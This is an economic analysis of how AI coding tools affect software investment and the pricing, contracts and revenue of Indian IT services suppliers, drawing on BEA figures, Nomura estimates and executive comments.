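BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows only a modest rise in US spending on software built in-house, from $75.3 billion in 2020 to $97.4 billion in 2024, or about 7% a year. These figures end before coding agents were in wide use. BEA also calculates this spending from the pay of programmers and systems analysts, so the total doesn't increase when a sales manager builds an application by describing it to a model, or when a programmer writes twice as much for the same salary.

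Packaged software prices rose by 2.3% in 2024, which doesn't suggest that publishers were under pressure either. There is better evidence that companies are taking work back from outsourcing firms. Executives at Indian suppliers told Reuters they were losing some tasks entirely because customers now did them in-house with AI.

### Paying for hours or for results

India's IT services industry earns about $315 billion a year, much of it from maintaining and extending other companies' business systems. It has traditionally billed for its engineers' time. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle*, gives the example of a job that took five engineers and now takes three. What the client saves depends on the contract. Suppose the supplier charges $60,000 a year per engineer and pays $45,000, and the AI tool is free:

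| Contract | Client pays | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI, any contract | $300,000 | $75,000 |
| Billed by engineers' time | $180,000 | $45,000 |
| Fixed fee, or a fee per result | $300,000 | $165,000 |
| Cost saving split equally | $255,000 | $120,000 |

The supplier saves $90,000 in each case. When it bills for time, the client saves $120,000, a pass-through of 133%, because the client also stops paying the supplier's profit on the two engineers who leave. Using AI well therefore reduces the supplier's profit by $30,000 on such a contract. Under a fixed fee or a fee per result, such as a price for each invoice processed, the supplier keeps the whole saving unless the client negotiates a lower fee.

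Older evidence fits this pattern. Q/P Management Group describes a study of 160 projects at one Indian software firm from 1999 to 2002, in which prices adjusted for quality fell by 5% a year on contracts billed by time and rose by 9% a year on fixed-price ones. The study also reports a 14.5% fall for all projects together, which is outside the range of the two groups, so its figures should be treated with caution.

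Suppliers are moving away from billing by time. K Krithivasan, chief executive of the largest supplier, Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), told Reuters that about 80% of contracts in its segment for finance, human resources and other business services now tie payment to results. A person with knowledge of the matter said the share had doubled since late 2023. This segment mostly runs clients' office processes, so the figure may be quite different for software development.

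Contracts that share savings are rarer, and the known examples rest on accounts from unnamed people familiar with them. Cognizant agreed in February 2026 to split AI-related cost savings with the truck maker Daimler Truck. Under a June 2025 cloud management deal, the German utility E.ON pays HCLTech nothing for the first year, and later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results. Both sides have a reason to use AI, but they must agree on what the work would have cost without it. Forecasts were an unreliable baseline in the Itaú, Google and Fiserv projects, and in these contracts the buyer and supplier also have opposite interests in how high the baseline is set.

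### What clients ask for and what they get

Clients have asked for large price cuts. Sandeep Kalra, chief executive of the mid-sized supplier Persistent Systems, told Reuters that clients wanted the same work for 25% to 30% less, delivered faster. Dhruvaraj reports that some clients are asking for cuts of the same size in the middle of a contract, while others want more work for the same money or a share of the gains. Sridhar Mantha, who heads a generative AI services business, told her that AI changes within months while contracts change over years. Gartner analyst Biswajit Maity said such early renegotiations were becoming more common but were not yet widespread, and mostly involved large companies that could measure what AI had saved.

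The best estimate of the price cuts clients actually get, rather than request, comes from the Japanese bank Nomura. *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (webindia123, 2026) reports that clients now save 25% to 40%, with the largest savings on application development, maintenance and infrastructure. Before AI, they typically already got a discount of 15% to 25% when they renewed a contract.

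At the middle of each range, a $100 contract would once have renewed at $80 and now renews at $67.50, so the client pays about 16% less than it would have without AI. The 26% gain in the Copilot field experiments would cut a supplier's total costs by about 12% if programmers account for 60% of those costs, and by 16.5% if they account for 80%, before the supplier pays for tokens. By this rough comparison, clients are getting all of the savings measured in the experiments, or more.

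Suppliers can afford that only if their own productivity gains are larger than in those trials, or if they expect them to grow. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, told analysts that some rivals guarantee their prices on the assumption that productivity will rise by 70% to 80% over five to seven years. If output per engineer rises by 75%, the cost of each piece of work falls by 43%. A supplier that promises a price based on that saving but achieves only half the productivity gain has to cover the difference itself. Joshi said his company had declined to take the risk, and Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

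Suppliers also benefit financially from saved labor only when the freed engineers leave or move to other paid work. TCS cut more than 12,000 jobs in 2025, but Reuters found no other Indian supplier that had announced mass layoffs in the AI era.

### How a 30% cut becomes a 3% fall

Nomura expects lower prices to reduce the suppliers' revenue by only 3% to 4% in the financial year that ends in March 2027. This is consistent with cuts of 25% to 40%, because only some contracts come up for renewal each year and the suppliers would have given discounts anyway:

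yearly fall in revenue due to AI = share of revenue repriced that year × extra price cut

The extra cut here is the new discount minus the old one, or 12.5 percentage points at the midpoints of Nomura's ranges.

| Share of revenue repriced in the year | Extra cut of 10 points | 12.5 points | 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fifth (five-year contracts) | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| One-quarter (four-year contracts) | 2.5% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
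| One-third (three-year contracts) | 3.3% | 4.2% | 5.0% |

Nomura's estimate is near the middle of the table. If more clients reopened their contracts early, a larger share would be repriced in a year, and the fall would be steeper but end sooner. Shorter contracts, which Reuters also reports, have the same effect.

Nomura thinks the drag could begin to ease within two to three quarters, because a large part of the business has already been through one round of cuts. Comments from TCS, Infosys and Cognizant also suggested that the pace was no longer increasing. Two weeks earlier, the Indian brokerage Systematix thought the pressure on prices of traditional work could increase in the near to medium term, according to webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026). Better models could also start a second round of cuts. The end of the drag would only stop prices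 from falling further, so a client that had won a 30% cut would keep it.

### How much of the slowdown is due to AI

The large suppliers are barely growing. In April to June 2026, the median large supplier's revenue rose by about 0.35% on the previous quarter, excluding exchange-rate changes (ANI's *Indian IT Sector Growth Muted Amid AI Deflation, Geopolitics* (2026)). AI is only one of the causes. According to the rating agency Crisil, the slowdown has already lasted four years, so it began before AI tools could do much of the suppliers' work (IANS's *India IT Sector Growth Muted Over AI Disruptions* (2026)). Clients have also postponed optional projects because of wars, tariffs and high energy prices. Business Standard's *Large TCVs mask weakness in small deals at leading Indian IT companies* (2026) attributes the shortage of small projects to both this caution and AI-led price pressure.

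A single client can also have a large effect on growth. Infosys forecast growth of 1.5% to 3.5% for the year to March 2027, and Deccan Herald reports that one large European manufacturer will reduce that growth by 0.75 to 1 point. That is a quarter of Nomura's estimate of the entire AI effect. Infosys attributed the reduction to lower spending by the client and to its own decision not to pursue a deal that would have earned too little.

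Competition for the remaining work is severe. HCLTech's chief executive, C Vijayakumar, said his company had walked away from deals that would have added at least $1 billion to the $9.3 billion it won in the year to March 2026. Smaller rivals are taking business from the large companies. In April to June, dollar revenue grew by 16% at Persistent and by a third at Coforge, both mid-sized suppliers, while it grew by 1% to 3% at TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech. AI adds to this competition because a supplier no longer needs a huge workforce to win a large contract. But when a client switches to a cheaper supplier, nobody can say how much of the lower price comes from AI and how much from the new supplier's eagerness to win the work.

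A weaker rupee can hide a fall in a supplier's dollar revenue or let it cut prices. Crisil expects the rupee to lose 5% to 7% of its value this financial year. A supplier that bills in dollars and reports in rupees would then show growth of about 6% even if its dollar revenue stayed the same. Its engineers' pay would also cost less in dollars. If a supplier spends $60 in rupees for every $100 it bills, a 6% fall in the rupee saves it $3.60, so it can cut its price by that much without using AI or losing any profit. Even with this help, the large companies' operating margin was only about 16.3% in April to June, after pay rises and competitive pricing.

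Nomura's comparison with earlier discounts accounts for the usual bargaining at renewal but not for an unusually weak market, so the extra 16% is probably too high an estimate of the effect of AI alone on prices.

### Whether new work fills the gap

Krithivasan told Reuters that TCS had so far made up for AI-related losses with new work. Across the industry, Nomura estimates that AI-related business is about 10% of the total and expects it to reach 15% to 20% by March 2028. If revenue is 100 today and all other work shrinks by 3.5% a year until then, that other work would fall from 90 to about 86. Total revenue would then be 101 if AI work makes up 15% of it, or 107 if AI work makes up 20%. New work would therefore make up for the decline, but only barely at the lower end of Nomura's range.

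There are reasons to doubt the higher figure. ANI reports that most AI projects are still short, and the research firm UnearthInsight found no meaningful jump in growth, margins or revenue per employee from AI deals or from suppliers' own use of AI. Nomura expects that over the next one to two years large companies will sell suppliers some of the offices they run for themselves in India, giving suppliers another source of work. But Krithivasan said in the spring that clients were expanding these offices.

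He also said that clients were cutting costs to pay for AI projects. A client that saves $3 million on maintenance and spends it on a new system has the same bill as before and more software to maintain.

### How much more software buyers want

US businesses as a whole spent on software at an annual rate of $782 billion at the end of 2025, up from $710 billion a year earlier, according to BEA's *Private fixed investment*. Software prices fell by about 2.6% over that year, so businesses bought about 13% more software for 10% more money.

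Lower prices can explain only a small part of this. If they were the only cause, each 1% fall in price would have raised purchases by 5%, which is hard to believe. By Fleming's figures, the volume of software spending had been growing by 9.3% a year since 2007, long before AI assistants. The AI boom also adds to demand, since companies buy software to use AI.

The official volume figures also make it hard to see how buyers respond to price, because BEA calculates volume by dividing spending by its price index. In the first quarter of 2026, volume rose by 5% in BEA's *Real private fixed investment, chained quantity index*, while prices fell by about 3%. Spending therefore rose by only about 2%, and the rest of the volume increase came from the fall in the price index. If the index fell too far that quarter, the 5% figure overstates how much more software businesses bought.

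Software investment kept growing after that, at an annual rate of 9.6% in the third quarter of 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*), about the same as its average rate since 2007.
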